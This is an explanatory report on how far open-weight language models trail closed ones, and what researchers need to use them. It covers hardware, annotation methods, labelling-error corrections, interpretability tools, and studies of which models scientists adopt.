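Low prices are of little use if the model can't do the work. The usual measure of how open-weight models perform against closed ones is the open-closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from two months to more than a year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind closed models since January. Its previous estimate, in October 2025, was about three months. Its *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on narrower tests. GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index in October 2026, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open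 models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Mozilla used a different method and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that each model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to these lengths and found that they doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models could handle tasks about 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as long as open models could. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and Epoch found that the gap had widened slightly.

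The Hugging Face report puts the lag at two to five months, using a combined ranking called AI World. According to 凤凰网, the report also shows that the gap between open and closed models differs greatly between two tests. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the leading model 74%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, and most of the open models tested scored below 10%. Companies generally use the name "Flash" for a smaller, cheaper model, so the best open model might score higher than 13%. Even so, open models that nearly match closed ones in programming evidently don't match them in every kind of research.

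Lambert and Brand find that the performance of Chinese open models overtook that of American ones in late 2024, but their comparison doesn't show how far open models lag behind closed ones. In the Interconnects essay, Lambert gives an informed opinion, rather than a measurement, that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. Lambert expects the gap to grow as closed developers train on specialised work, such as law and healthcare, for which the public web offers little material.

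### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the lag is defined. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), gives a typical definition, which counts the months between the release of a new open model and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The method measures how long open models took to match a score that closed models had already reached, so it cannot show how long they will take to reach 60.

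The gap between open-weight and closed models can also look larger in points than in months. Epoch compares its average gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months is only half as long, partly because progress comes in jumps. The lag for a given score is counted from when a closed model first reaches it, no matter how far that model exceeds it. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes its central estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

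The choice of test probably matters more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot obtain. This is probably because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Closed developers can do this too, so the larger lag on private benchmarks suggests that open models gain more from it. An older comparison on WeirdML, a set of deliberately unusual machine-learning problems, fits this pattern. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had matched OpenAI's o1 on these problems eleven months after o1's release, although DeepSeek-R1 was by then reputed to have nearly caught up.

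Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses different benchmarks for each period, because old ones become too easy to separate good models. By its measure, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2, the closed models that begin its latest period. The LessWrong analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Both can be right, because the paper measures how long open models take to match the first closed models of each period, while the LessWrong analysis tracks fixed score levels over time. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag shrank from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. It warned that this did not show how soon open models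 would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

All of these figures compare released models, and developers keep models to themselves for a while before release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. This delay hardly matters to university researchers, since nobody outside the company could have used the model before then, but it does affect estimates of how far ahead the closed developers' own researchers are.

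Benchmarks can also leave out much of what makes a model useful. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their combined measure. They attribute this partly to the software around Fable and partly to the imperfect match between benchmarks and real tasks. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led a test in which developers voted on website code but trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work. Under the standard Elo formula, this means judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Open-weight models are also weaker at handling very long texts. In a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%, compared with 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That difference matters to anyone who wants a model to search a whole archive.

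### The case of theoretical physics

Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (October 2026), a group of American particle theorists, rate open models less highly than the benchmark averages would suggest. Their *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* sets out what their field needs from the Genesis Mission, a United States government programme to speed up science with AI. They would like to use open models, partly because they cost less, but find them "qualitatively less useful for general theoretical physics tasks" and estimate that they are six months to a year behind closed models. They argue that theorists would be at a disadvantage if institutions made them rely on open models alone.

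They reason that theoretical physics consists of solving hard problems, each of which leads to new ones, so general problem-solving ability has no substitute. A weak model also does harm in conversation, because its poor answers confuse users and waste their time. In sorting interview answers, by contrast, a better model adds little once the current one is accurate enough, and a lag of six months or a year makes no practical difference.

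The paper doesn't test open and closed models on physics problems, and it describes the figure of six months to a year as a common rule of thumb. The physicists also have a reason to stress the difference, because they are asking for funded access to the best closed models. But their impression agrees with the longer lags on private tests and the wide gap on Terminal-Bench-Science. For original theoretical work, it deserves more weight than Epoch's figure of four months, which averages over many kinds of task. It is less clear which estimate fits routine calculations, and the paper recommends benchmarks that would show which tasks don't require the best models.

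### What each kind of machine allows

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run a model of 8 billion weights at 4 bits, which is enough to try out prompts, label texts and examine the internals of a small model. If its memory delivers 100 GB a second, it could produce up to 25 tokens a second. At that speed, producing 10,000 labels of 20 tokens takes a little over two hours, plus the time to process the texts. Laptops also matter to people who use a model on someone else's servers. Fleming and colleagues point out that an agent needs a computer on which to edit files and run programs, and that a good laptop or workstation is often adequate, although it can be hard for a junior researcher to afford.

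A group with a single processor can begin to change models. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory can train a LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion weights. An 80 GB processor can run a model with 30 billion weights at 16 bits, with every intermediate value open to inspection, or one with about 120 billion at 4 bits. Models that fit on one processor perform considerably worse than the best models. The usual figures for how far open models lag don't reflect this, because they describe models far too big for one processor. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one processor scored 23 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 10 points below for the best that fits on one server. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the models that had led the field a year or less earlier. A single processor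 is therefore much better suited to research on how models work, or on a task with a fixed standard of accuracy, than to research that depends on the newest abilities.

One server in a university cluster, with eight 80 GB processors, has 640 GB of memory. That is enough to fine-tune every weight of a model with about 30 billion weights, or to run DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits and examine its internals. The continued pretraining run that would cost $1,000 on rented hardware would take such a server about 42 hours. Getting that time may be difficult, because supercomputer centres usually allocate it on the basis of promised results. Fleming and colleagues object that AI research requires experiments that may produce no physics results. Theorists also tend to work with AI in long exploratory sessions, which don't suit a system that queues jobs and runs them in batches.

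Hosted services give the widest choice of models for the least equipment. They are the practical option for work that needs the strongest reasoning, for large open models a group uses only occasionally, and for training adapters on models too large for the group's own hardware. Some universities and countries run their own services, which can keep sensitive data in-house. For the physicists, subscriptions to the best closed models are affordable but still a noticeable expense, and the API access they need to build their own agents can cost much more.

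Research on the internals of the largest open models still requires control of the machines they run on. A group that wanted to record and alter the intermediate values of Kimi K3 for two days would pay about $2,900 to rent the twenty processors that the download requires. Many funded groups could afford that, but they would also need someone who could get the model running across twenty processors within that time.

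## Methods guides: the skills a research project demands

Methods guides for researchers show in detail which skills users still need after downloading a free model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) teaches social scientists and humanities scholars to sort texts into categories with a language model. It includes ready-made code that people with little programming experience can run in a browser. In a hypothetical project that follows much the same steps, a group of social scientists has 50,000 letters that residents sent to city councils about housing plans, half from homeowners and half from tenants. The group wants to know whether homeowners or tenants more often argue that a plan is unfair, and intends to label every letter with an open-weight model.

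### Defining the category

Before choosing a model, the group must decide what counts as an argument about unfairness. A tenant who writes that the building noise always ends up on the same street could be complaining about the noise or about who has to put up with it. Social scientists settle such cases in a codebook, which gives a definition, rules for borderline texts and examples. Without one, nobody will know what the 50,000 labels measure. Fang and colleagues warn that a model can't make up for a vague concept, or find something the texts hardly contain, such as a writer's personality in social media posts. Writing a good codebook takes knowledge of the subject and some practice in labelling by hand.

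A language model seems worth trying for this group, because 50,000 letters are too many to read and people express unfairness in too many ways for a keyword search to work well. Other projects may not need one. Fang and colleagues note that labelling by hand can be cheaper for a small project, once researchers count the time spent on learning and testing. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, add that a keyword search may beat a language model on some tasks.

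### Choosing a model and version

Stoltz and colleagues sum up their advice as "Start Small, Start Open, and Validate". They doubt that public benchmarks show how well a model will do on a particular social science task. Test questions can leak into the training data, and one small Qwen model could reproduce fragments of 223 questions from a well-known mathematics test. Some tests also don't measure what their names suggest. A popular general benchmark includes moral questions whose answers depend on agreement among a few crowd workers, so the housing group can learn little from it about how a model will treat arguments about fairness. Stoltz and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest model that does well on texts the researchers have labelled themselves. A small model also uses less energy, and more colleagues can repeat the work on the machines they have.

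*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the most capable model available. It found that with Llama models, the risk of a wrong statistical conclusion was 50% at 1 billion weights, 37% at 8 billion and 32% at 70 billion. But most of the improvement came by 8 billion, so a group can reasonably start at about that size if it is willing to switch to a larger model when the tests go badly.

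The group should use the same version of its chosen model throughout the project. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of bias in models that label texts, found that models err in different directions. Some are lenient, which in a study of content moderation would make a website look safer than it is. Others favour neutral labels, which makes public opinion look less divided. Changing models halfway through could therefore reverse a finding even if the analysis stayed the same.

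### The case for open weights

Although a closed model would be easier to start with, Michaelov and colleagues argue that it is the wrong choice for most research that draws conclusions about language models. As described earlier, its versions change, the system around it is hidden, and its probabilities and internal values are unavailable. A closed model could support evaluations and comparisons of models only if its developer removed these obstacles, for example by guaranteeing lasting access to exact versions, and they know of no developer that does this.

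One of their examples shows why the probabilities matter. A camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be an unusual choice but would work, while water would not. To test whether a language model captures this difference, a researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to "leaves" and "water". A closed model returns only its top answer, which may be neither word. Asking the model which of the two is better tests a different ability, answering questions, and may favour larger models with more fine-tuning.

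Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models when researchers can check the output, such as a mathematical proof, and as evidence that some system can do a task. A closed model's score can also serve as a rough upper mark for comparison. Anyone who studies how AI products affect people, or whether they produce harmful output, should generally study the products people use.

They also answer the objection that open models need more computing power and expertise. They reply that a closed model's ease of use doesn't make its results reliable, and that it is unclear what anyone learns from unreliable conclusions. They add that the barriers are getting lower, since a software library called transformers runs many kinds of model with the same code and some hosting companies return probabilities.

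The reply is convincing about reliability, but it doesn't help a group that has no programmer. It also applies less well to the housing project, which makes a claim about residents rather than about a model. If the group hand-labels a random sample of the same letters, it can measure and correct a closed model's errors without knowing how the model works. The problem comes later, when another team wants to repeat the labelling and the model is no longer available. Privacy may rule out a closed model before then, because Fang and colleagues say that researchers need participants' explicit consent to send personal data to an outside API, and people who wrote to their council presumably never gave it. That rules out hosted open models too, so the group would have to run a model on university machines.

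### Running the model

Salgado and colleagues explain two problems with pasting letters into a chat window, which is how many people would begin. Chat windows often hide settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks each token. And if the pasted text is longer than the model can take, the software may drop part of it without warning. A short program avoids both problems by sending one letter at a time with identical instructions and saving each answer in a table.

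Software handles much of the remaining work. Ollama, a free program, downloads a model with one command and makes it available to the group's own code with another. Structured output restricts the answers to a fixed form, so that the table contains "1" rather than "one" or "I would give this letter a 1". Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers more consistent, although Salgado and colleagues point out that rounding in the processor's arithmetic can still cause small differences between runs.

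This requires elementary programming, which Salgado and colleagues list as a barrier for qualitative researchers. A beginner's worst mistakes are those that produce no error message. For example, a script that skips a failed request can shift every later label by one row, and the table will still look fine. A researcher would catch this by counting the rows and reading twenty letters next to their labels.

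### Instructions and hand-labelled letters

The codebook now becomes the model's instructions, or prompt. Fang and colleagues suggest plain wording, a few labelled examples, step-by-step reasoning for difficult categories, and an assigned role, such as an expert in educational assessment. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), written for scholars of business strategy, prefers a neutral role and suggests letting the model answer that it cannot judge. The group can try both versions and compare each version's output with its own labels.

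To do that, it needs letters that careful human coders have already labelled. Fang and colleagues used expert labels to check a model's ratings of how specific students' study goals were, on a scale from 0 to 2. On ten conversations, the model's agreement with experts was only 0.222 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It had rated seven of the ten goals one point too high, and in its explanations it also gave credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which are separate qualities. After several rounds of rewriting, agreement reached 0.894. A programmer could have calculated the 0.222, but it took someone familiar with goal-setting theory to see that the model was mixing up three concepts.

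If the group keeps rewriting its prompt to suit the labelled letters, the final score will overstate the prompt's accuracy. Suppose the group tests ten prompts on 150 letters, and each prompt is right 85% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score almost 90% on average through luck. Fang and colleagues therefore divide the labelled texts into three parts. With 1,000 labelled letters, the group could use 150 to improve the prompts, 550 to choose among the finished ones, and 300 for a single final test. It should also decide beforehand what score would be good enough.

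Even 300 letters leave a lot of uncertainty about each group of residents. If 60 of them are from tenants and argue unfairness, the estimated share of those 60 that the model finds has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### How labelling errors distort a comparison

An overall score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that 30% of homeowners' letters and 40% of tenants' letters actually argue unfairness. In the first case below, the model finds 80% of these letters in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In the second, it finds 90% of the homeowners' letters that argue unfairness and wrongly flags 10% of their other letters. Tenants make the argument less directly, so the model finds only 65% of theirs and wrongly flags 5% of their other letters.

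| | Homeowners | Tenants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share arguing unfairness | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Model's share, same error rates | 31% | 38% | +7 points |
| Model's share, different error rates | 34% | 29% | −5 points |

The model is right about 86.5% of the letters in both cases. When the error rates are the same, the difference shrinks but keeps its direction. A model that finds a share *s* of the true cases and wrongly adds a share *f* of the others multiplies the true difference by *s* − *f*, here 0.7. When the error rates differ, the group wrongly concludes that homeowners argue unfairness more often.

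More letters won't help. With 25,000 from each group, the false difference of 5 points is about twelve times its standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, so it would be highly significant in any standard test. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as choosing a particular pattern of errors. In its medical example, a model that searches patient records for a side effect must miss it equally often among treated and untreated patients. The group can check for this problem by calculating error rates separately for homeowners and tenants, but it has to think of doing so.

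### How often plausible choices lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues tested how common such mistakes are. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, on topics including political ideology, hate speech and humour. They had 18 models label the texts with several reasonable prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

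Labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the study, produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. If hypotheses with and without a real difference are weighted equally, the overall risk is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% from random labels.

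High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still had a 50% risk of leading to a wrong conclusion. Results close to the threshold of significance were especially unreliable. Baumann and colleagues could explain only 15% of the variation in total, so a researcher has little way to predict which results will be wrong. With accuracy held constant, details of the prompt made up less than 1% of the explained variation. A better prompt still helps, mainly by raising accuracy.

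The freedom to choose a model and prompt also makes cheating easy. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt before the analysis and report every combination they tried.

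The 31% is not a measure of the error rate in published research. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Answers were limited to 20 tokens, which left no room to reason before giving a label. About half the hypotheses came from splitting texts by a keyword, which is cruder than most real research questions. Results just below and just above the significance threshold also counted as opposite conclusions. The finding that good agreement between human coders didn't predict safer results needs particular caution, because Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which coders disagreed. Most of the tasks with a known agreement score therefore had a perfect one, which left little variation to compare.

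### Correcting the estimates

Hand-labelled letters can also be used to correct the model's estimate. The simplest correction takes the model's share for all the letters and adds the gap between the human and model shares in a random sample. Suppose the group samples 500 tenants' letters and by chance draws too many that argue unfairness. The human coders find such arguments in 43% of them and the model in 31%. Adding this gap of 12 points to the model's 29% for all tenants gives 41%, which is closer to the true 40% than the coders' 43%. The model's share is 2 points higher in the sample than for all tenants, which shows that the sample was unusual, and the correction removes this part of the sampling error.

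The gain depends on how accurate the model is. With 500 hand-labelled letters from each group, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points using the human labels alone and 2.3 after correction. The 50,000 machine labels add as much precision as about 700 extra hand-labelled letters. If the model were right 97% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points, the same as from about 6,600 hand-labelled letters alone.

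This helps to explain why, in Baumann and colleagues' study, 1,000 human labels used alone gave a lower overall risk on average, about 20%, than any method that included model labels. Corrections brought the rate of false findings down towards the 5% that researchers normally accept, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. In the housing example, a corrected difference needs to be about 4.5 points to count as significant, so the group would usually miss a true difference of 3 points. Whether that is worse than a false finding depends on how the group will use the answer.

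Fang and colleagues list six software packages that calculate corrections, including some for regression analysis. The packages require information on how the group chose the hand-labelled letters. If the coders picked letters that looked interesting, or sampled more from the rare category without recording by how much, the corrected estimate can be wrong too. It also helps to save the model's probabilities, which anyone who runs an open-weight model can do. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that using the full set of probabilities for each text, and not just the most likely label, can change how precise the corrected estimate is.

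### Fine-tuning, if prompting is not enough

If the model keeps missing tenants' arguments, the group can fine-tune it on labelled letters. Stoltz and colleagues describe the usual low-memory method, QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantised model. They cite a study of political stances in which performance generally improved with more training examples. They also warn that a model tuned for a narrow task loses flexibility. Finally, they describe older models, such as BERT, that read a whole text at once and produce numbers for a classifier instead of writing an answer. These are often small and good at sorting texts.

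The training letters must be separate from the test letters, or the model may score well by memorizing the test letters. They should also include enough from tenants, since a model trained mostly on homeowners' letters could make the imbalance worse. Fine-tuning changes the error rates, so the group has to repeat the final test and the correction with the new labels. If the group's coders disagree about what counts as unfair, the model will learn their inconsistency, and the group would do better to return to the codebook.

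### Archiving for replication

To let another team reproduce the labels years later, the group has to save the exact model version and level of quantisation, the inference engine, the settings, every version of the prompt and every answer. Fang and colleagues' code logs most of this automatically. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded the model and to keep a copy of the weights, because hosting sites can remove or update them. Stoltz and colleagues value open weights mainly because a frozen copy lets others repeat the task and vary one step at a time.

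The group has to remove personal details from the logs before it publishes them. It should also wait to publish anything until the work is finished, because published letters and labels could end up in the training data of a model it tests later.

### Examining a model's internals

The housing group can measure how often the model misses tenants' arguments without knowing why. To explain the misses, a researcher could record the model's intermediate values at chosen layers, look for differences between letters it labels correctly and letters it mislabels, and change those values to see whether the label changes. The researcher would need to know how the layers fit together and how to use PyTorch, the programming library used for most such experiments.

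In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) present a tool that simplifies the programming. In standard PyTorch, a researcher writes a small function, attaches it to a point in the model, runs the text and then detaches the function. With NNsight, the researcher names the point and assigns it a new value. Their example takes three lines of code instead of six. The user raises three values in the middle of a Llama model, which changes its continuation of "The truth is the" from "truth" to "lie". The same code works on a public service that already has large models running, so the researcher doesn't have to set up a model. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the page for the current version, users can also apply changes to many texts at once.

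Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on model internals to show why this was needed. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that did poorly on a general knowledge test, although much better open models existed. The team suspects that engineering difficulties were part of the reason. Some researchers may also have preferred small models because they are easier to understand.

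Newer tools handle more of the engineering. *vllm lens* introduces a tool that is 8 to 44 times faster than earlier ones on a single processor and can run models spread over several machines, though it is less flexible at first. Neuronpedia (2026) expects people to use its interp-engine through an AI agent, by adding a short instruction to their prompt. Its developers compared the values it produces for more than 50 models with those from other tools, and found several errors in the other tools that a beginner would have had no reason to suspect.

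Researchers have to judge what an experiment proves, since no tool can do it for them. Raising three values changed the model's answer, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses them to separate truth from lies. A careful researcher would alter three other values by the same amount, try many different sentences, and check whether the original values rise without intervention when the model produces a false statement. Michaelov and colleagues similarly argue that open weights let researchers test a causal claim but don't guarantee that it is true.

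### Which skills remain

The table sorts the skills by how a group can get them. The middle category is an estimate based on how much Fang and colleagues explain from the beginning and how short the steps are, not on measured learning times.

| Skill | How a group can get it | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading and starting a model | Software | Fang and colleagues do it with two commands |
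| Keeping answers in a fixed form and logging them | Software | Fang and colleagues supply the code |
| Calculating a corrected estimate | Software | Fang and colleagues list six packages |
| Reading and changing internal values | Software, for people who know PyTorch | Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reduce it to a few lines |
| Running a program over thousands of texts | Weeks of teaching | Salgado and colleagues call coding a barrier, and Fang and colleagues' code is meant for beginners |
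| Writing prompts and testing them on separate texts | Weeks of teaching | Fang and colleagues give a fixed procedure |
| Training an adapter | Weeks of teaching | Stoltz and colleagues describe a standard method |
| Recording what others need to repeat the work | Weeks of teaching | Michaelov and colleagues provide a checklist |
| Defining a category that the texts can support | Trained judgement | Fang and colleagues find that unclear concepts limit any model |
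| Noticing errors that differ between groups | Trained judgement | *Benchmark Illusion* shows that they can change the result |
| Weighing false findings against missed ones | Trained judgement | Baumann and colleagues find that every correction involves this choice |
| Deciding what an experiment on internals proves | Trained judgement | Michaelov and colleagues warn that open weights don't guarantee a causal reading |

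Most of the judgement the housing project requires is ordinary social science. A sociologist who has spent years labelling interviews by hand already knows how to write a codebook and why two coders disagree, and mainly needs the skills that take weeks to learn. A computer scientist could have the model running in an afternoon but might never ask whether tenants differ in how they express unfairness. Someone with neither background could produce 50,000 labels and a statistically significant result, but would be the least likely to notice if the result was in the wrong direction.

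## Publication and download records: who uses the models and for what

Published papers and download counts are better evidence than methods guides of what people do with open-weight models. Papers describe projects in detail, but they cover only published work. Download counts cover almost everything, including failed projects, but don't show who downloaded a model or why.

### What researchers do with the weights

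Miller and colleagues arrived at their categories of use by reading papers. They chose eight families of open-weight models: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Qwen, Qwen1.5, Mistral and Phi-3. For each family, they searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named it in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers per family, excluding any with fewer than two citations. This produced 557 reviews of 516 papers, since some papers named several families. In 258 of these reviews (242 papers), the researchers had done something that required the weights. The share ranged from 12 of 100 papers for Falcon to 66 of 100 for Mistral.

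Of the 258 papers, 67% fine-tuned a model, usually on data that was new to it. Examining a model's internals and compressing a model so that it needs less computing power each appeared in 27%, and other modifications in 16%. Continued pretraining and combining models each appeared in about 8%. Only three papers tested how models ran on different hardware. Many papers did several of these things, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

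For comparison, the team reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used the model in 129 of them, always by prompting it and never by fine-tuning it. A separate search for fine-tuning through an API found eight more papers, all using older OpenAI models, which brought the total to 137. Providers can change even this limited fine-tuning access without notice. During the project, OpenAI cut the limit on customers' training data uploads from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes.

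Some research on open-weight models has reduced the resources that other groups need to use models. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to develop prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task while leaving most of its weights unchanged. Other papers have cited it more than 4,000 times. A year later, a university team modified GPT-2 to reduce the memory and computing needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. At least seven other papers in the sample used that method. A group that fine-tunes a model on one graphics card today may depend on such work even if it has never downloaded GPT-2. Less skilled groups can therefore benefit from this research even if only skilled groups can do it.

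Universities and other educational organisations contributed to 87% of the papers, companies to 50%, and the two together to 35%. Authors in the United States contributed to 65% and authors in China to 38%, including 12% that they wrote together. Britain and Canada followed with 6% each.

The 87% figure does not prove that open weights help institutions with little money. Miller and colleagues say universities probably dominate the sample because they publish more than companies do. The category includes Stanford as well as small teaching colleges, and more than a third of the papers had a company as a partner. Miller and colleagues do think universities benefit from open weights, because universities have talent but often can't afford to train a model from scratch.

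The team's selection of papers also limits the study. It covers papers from 2019 to 2024, before the current models. Ranking by citations favours established groups, and a newcomer's first paper may take years to be cited. The team also left out papers in which researchers only prompted an open model, because a closed model could have done the same. This would exclude a historian who runs Llama on a university server to keep court records private, although the open weights made the project possible.

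There seems to be reason to think that papers which name their model only in the body text use models differently, although Miller and colleagues see none. People who study a model tend to put its name in the title, while a medical team that uses one to sort patient notes may mention it once, under methods. The percentages are a good guide to what open weights allow in well-known AI research, but they don't reliably indicate how many people have been able to do research because of open weights.

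### Telling use from mention in 21 million articles

In a much larger study, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) avoided the problem of titles and abstracts by searching the full text of 21.3 million articles from a public collection of scientific texts. Dunivin found 157,446 articles that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026.

Finding a model's name in an article doesn't prove that the authors used the model. The word "solar" usually refers to the sun, and only rarely to a language model called SOLAR. An article may also name a model only to describe somebody else's work. Dunivin's procedure dealt with these problems in stages:

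1. A program searched for 159 names and their variants, and found at least one in 339,787 articles.
2. For names with other meanings, a classifier checked whether the passage referred to the language model. This removed nearly 119,000 articles.
3. Another classifier checked whether the authors had used the model or only mentioned it, which removed about 42,000 more.
4. A last classifier removed statements in which authors disclose that they used AI to polish their writing or for similar help. About 11,000 articles had no other use to report.

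Restricting the dates left the final 157,446. The classifiers were versions of SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text. To train the one that separates use from mention, Dunivin labelled 150 passages by hand, checked that a DeepSeek model's labels mostly matched these, and used the model to label 1,500 passages. SciBERT then matched DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time. Because 74% of the passages were genuine uses, a program that labelled every passage "use" would have been right 74% of the time, so the 89% is less impressive than it sounds.

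As with the letters to city councils, errors do more damage if they differ between groups. Dunivin reduced this risk by hiding the model's name from the classifier, so it could not learn that people who write about GPT have usually used it. But one passage is enough for an article to count, so articles that discuss a model at length have more chances to be counted by mistake.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) analyzed the use of foundation models (large models that others adapt for their own purposes) in about half a million papers. It found that the simpler method of counting citations overestimates adoption by 160%, giving 260 papers for every 100 that actually used a model.

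### Which models researchers choose

Dunivin separates articles that used one family of models from those that used several. Researchers who use one family have usually picked it as a tool, while those who use five are probably comparing them. This division is rough, because computer science is the main topic of 56% of the single-family articles and 71% of the others, so many single-family articles are also about AI. Medicine is the next most common topic, at 12% of the single-family articles and 7% of the others.

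The table gives the share of articles from the first half of 2026 that used each family.

| Model family | Articles using one family | Articles using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemini (closed) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (closed) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
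| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Across both columns, about 72% of the 45,125 articles used at least one open-weight family. Among single-family articles, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, and half of those that used an open-weight family used Qwen. Chinese families, including Qwen, made up about 60% of open-weight use. Llama's share peaked at 12.0% in 2025. Kimi's share was tiny, but its strongest versions were still new and papers appear long after the work begins, so this doesn't show that researchers dislike it.

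These percentages show which models researchers used but not how they accessed them. An article counts as open-weight use whether its authors fine-tuned Qwen on their own processors or sent prompts to a hosting company. Miller and colleagues counted only work that needed the weights, so the two studies can't be combined to estimate what share of all research depends on having them.

### The link with Chinese institutions

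Dunivin looked at 48,129 single-family articles for which the country of the first or last author's institution was known. After adjustment for publication date and research area, the odds of using an open-weight model were 2.23 times as high for articles from Chinese institutions as for articles with no visible link to China. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that Chinese institutions are 2.23 times as likely to use open weights. If 30% of the articles without a link used an open model, for example, their odds would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The odds for articles from Chinese institutions would then be 2.23 times that, or 0.96, which corresponds to a share of 49%.

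Without the adjustment for research area, the ratio was 2.87, so part of the raw difference is because Chinese researchers publish more in areas where open models are popular anyway. Authors with Chinese names at institutions outside China also had slightly higher odds, 1.23 times as high. Dunivin treats that result cautiously because a name is weak evidence of a connection with China.

A second calculation separated Chinese open-weight models from other open-weight models. It estimated how often each group of authors would choose each kind in 2026 if the groups worked in the same mix of research areas. Authors at Chinese institutions would choose Chinese open-weight models 37.1% of the time, compared with 9.2% for authors with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. In 2023, the shares for Chinese models were 2.2% and 0.3%.

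Dunivin concludes that openness itself does not explain the pattern, because Chinese researchers do not choose Llama or Mistral more often than other researchers do, as they should if they valued open weights as such. But a preference for open weights combined with a preference for a model that handles Chinese well would produce the same figures. Each of these articles used only one model family, so a researcher who wants an open model and picks Qwen cannot also count as choosing Llama.

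The fall in Llama's and Mistral's shares better supports Dunivin's view that researchers want a good, affordable model and that the best downloadable ones happen to be Chinese. As Dunivin acknowledges, neither result shows why researchers chose their models. Researchers who never considered reproducibility could still end up with a model that makes their work easier to repeat.

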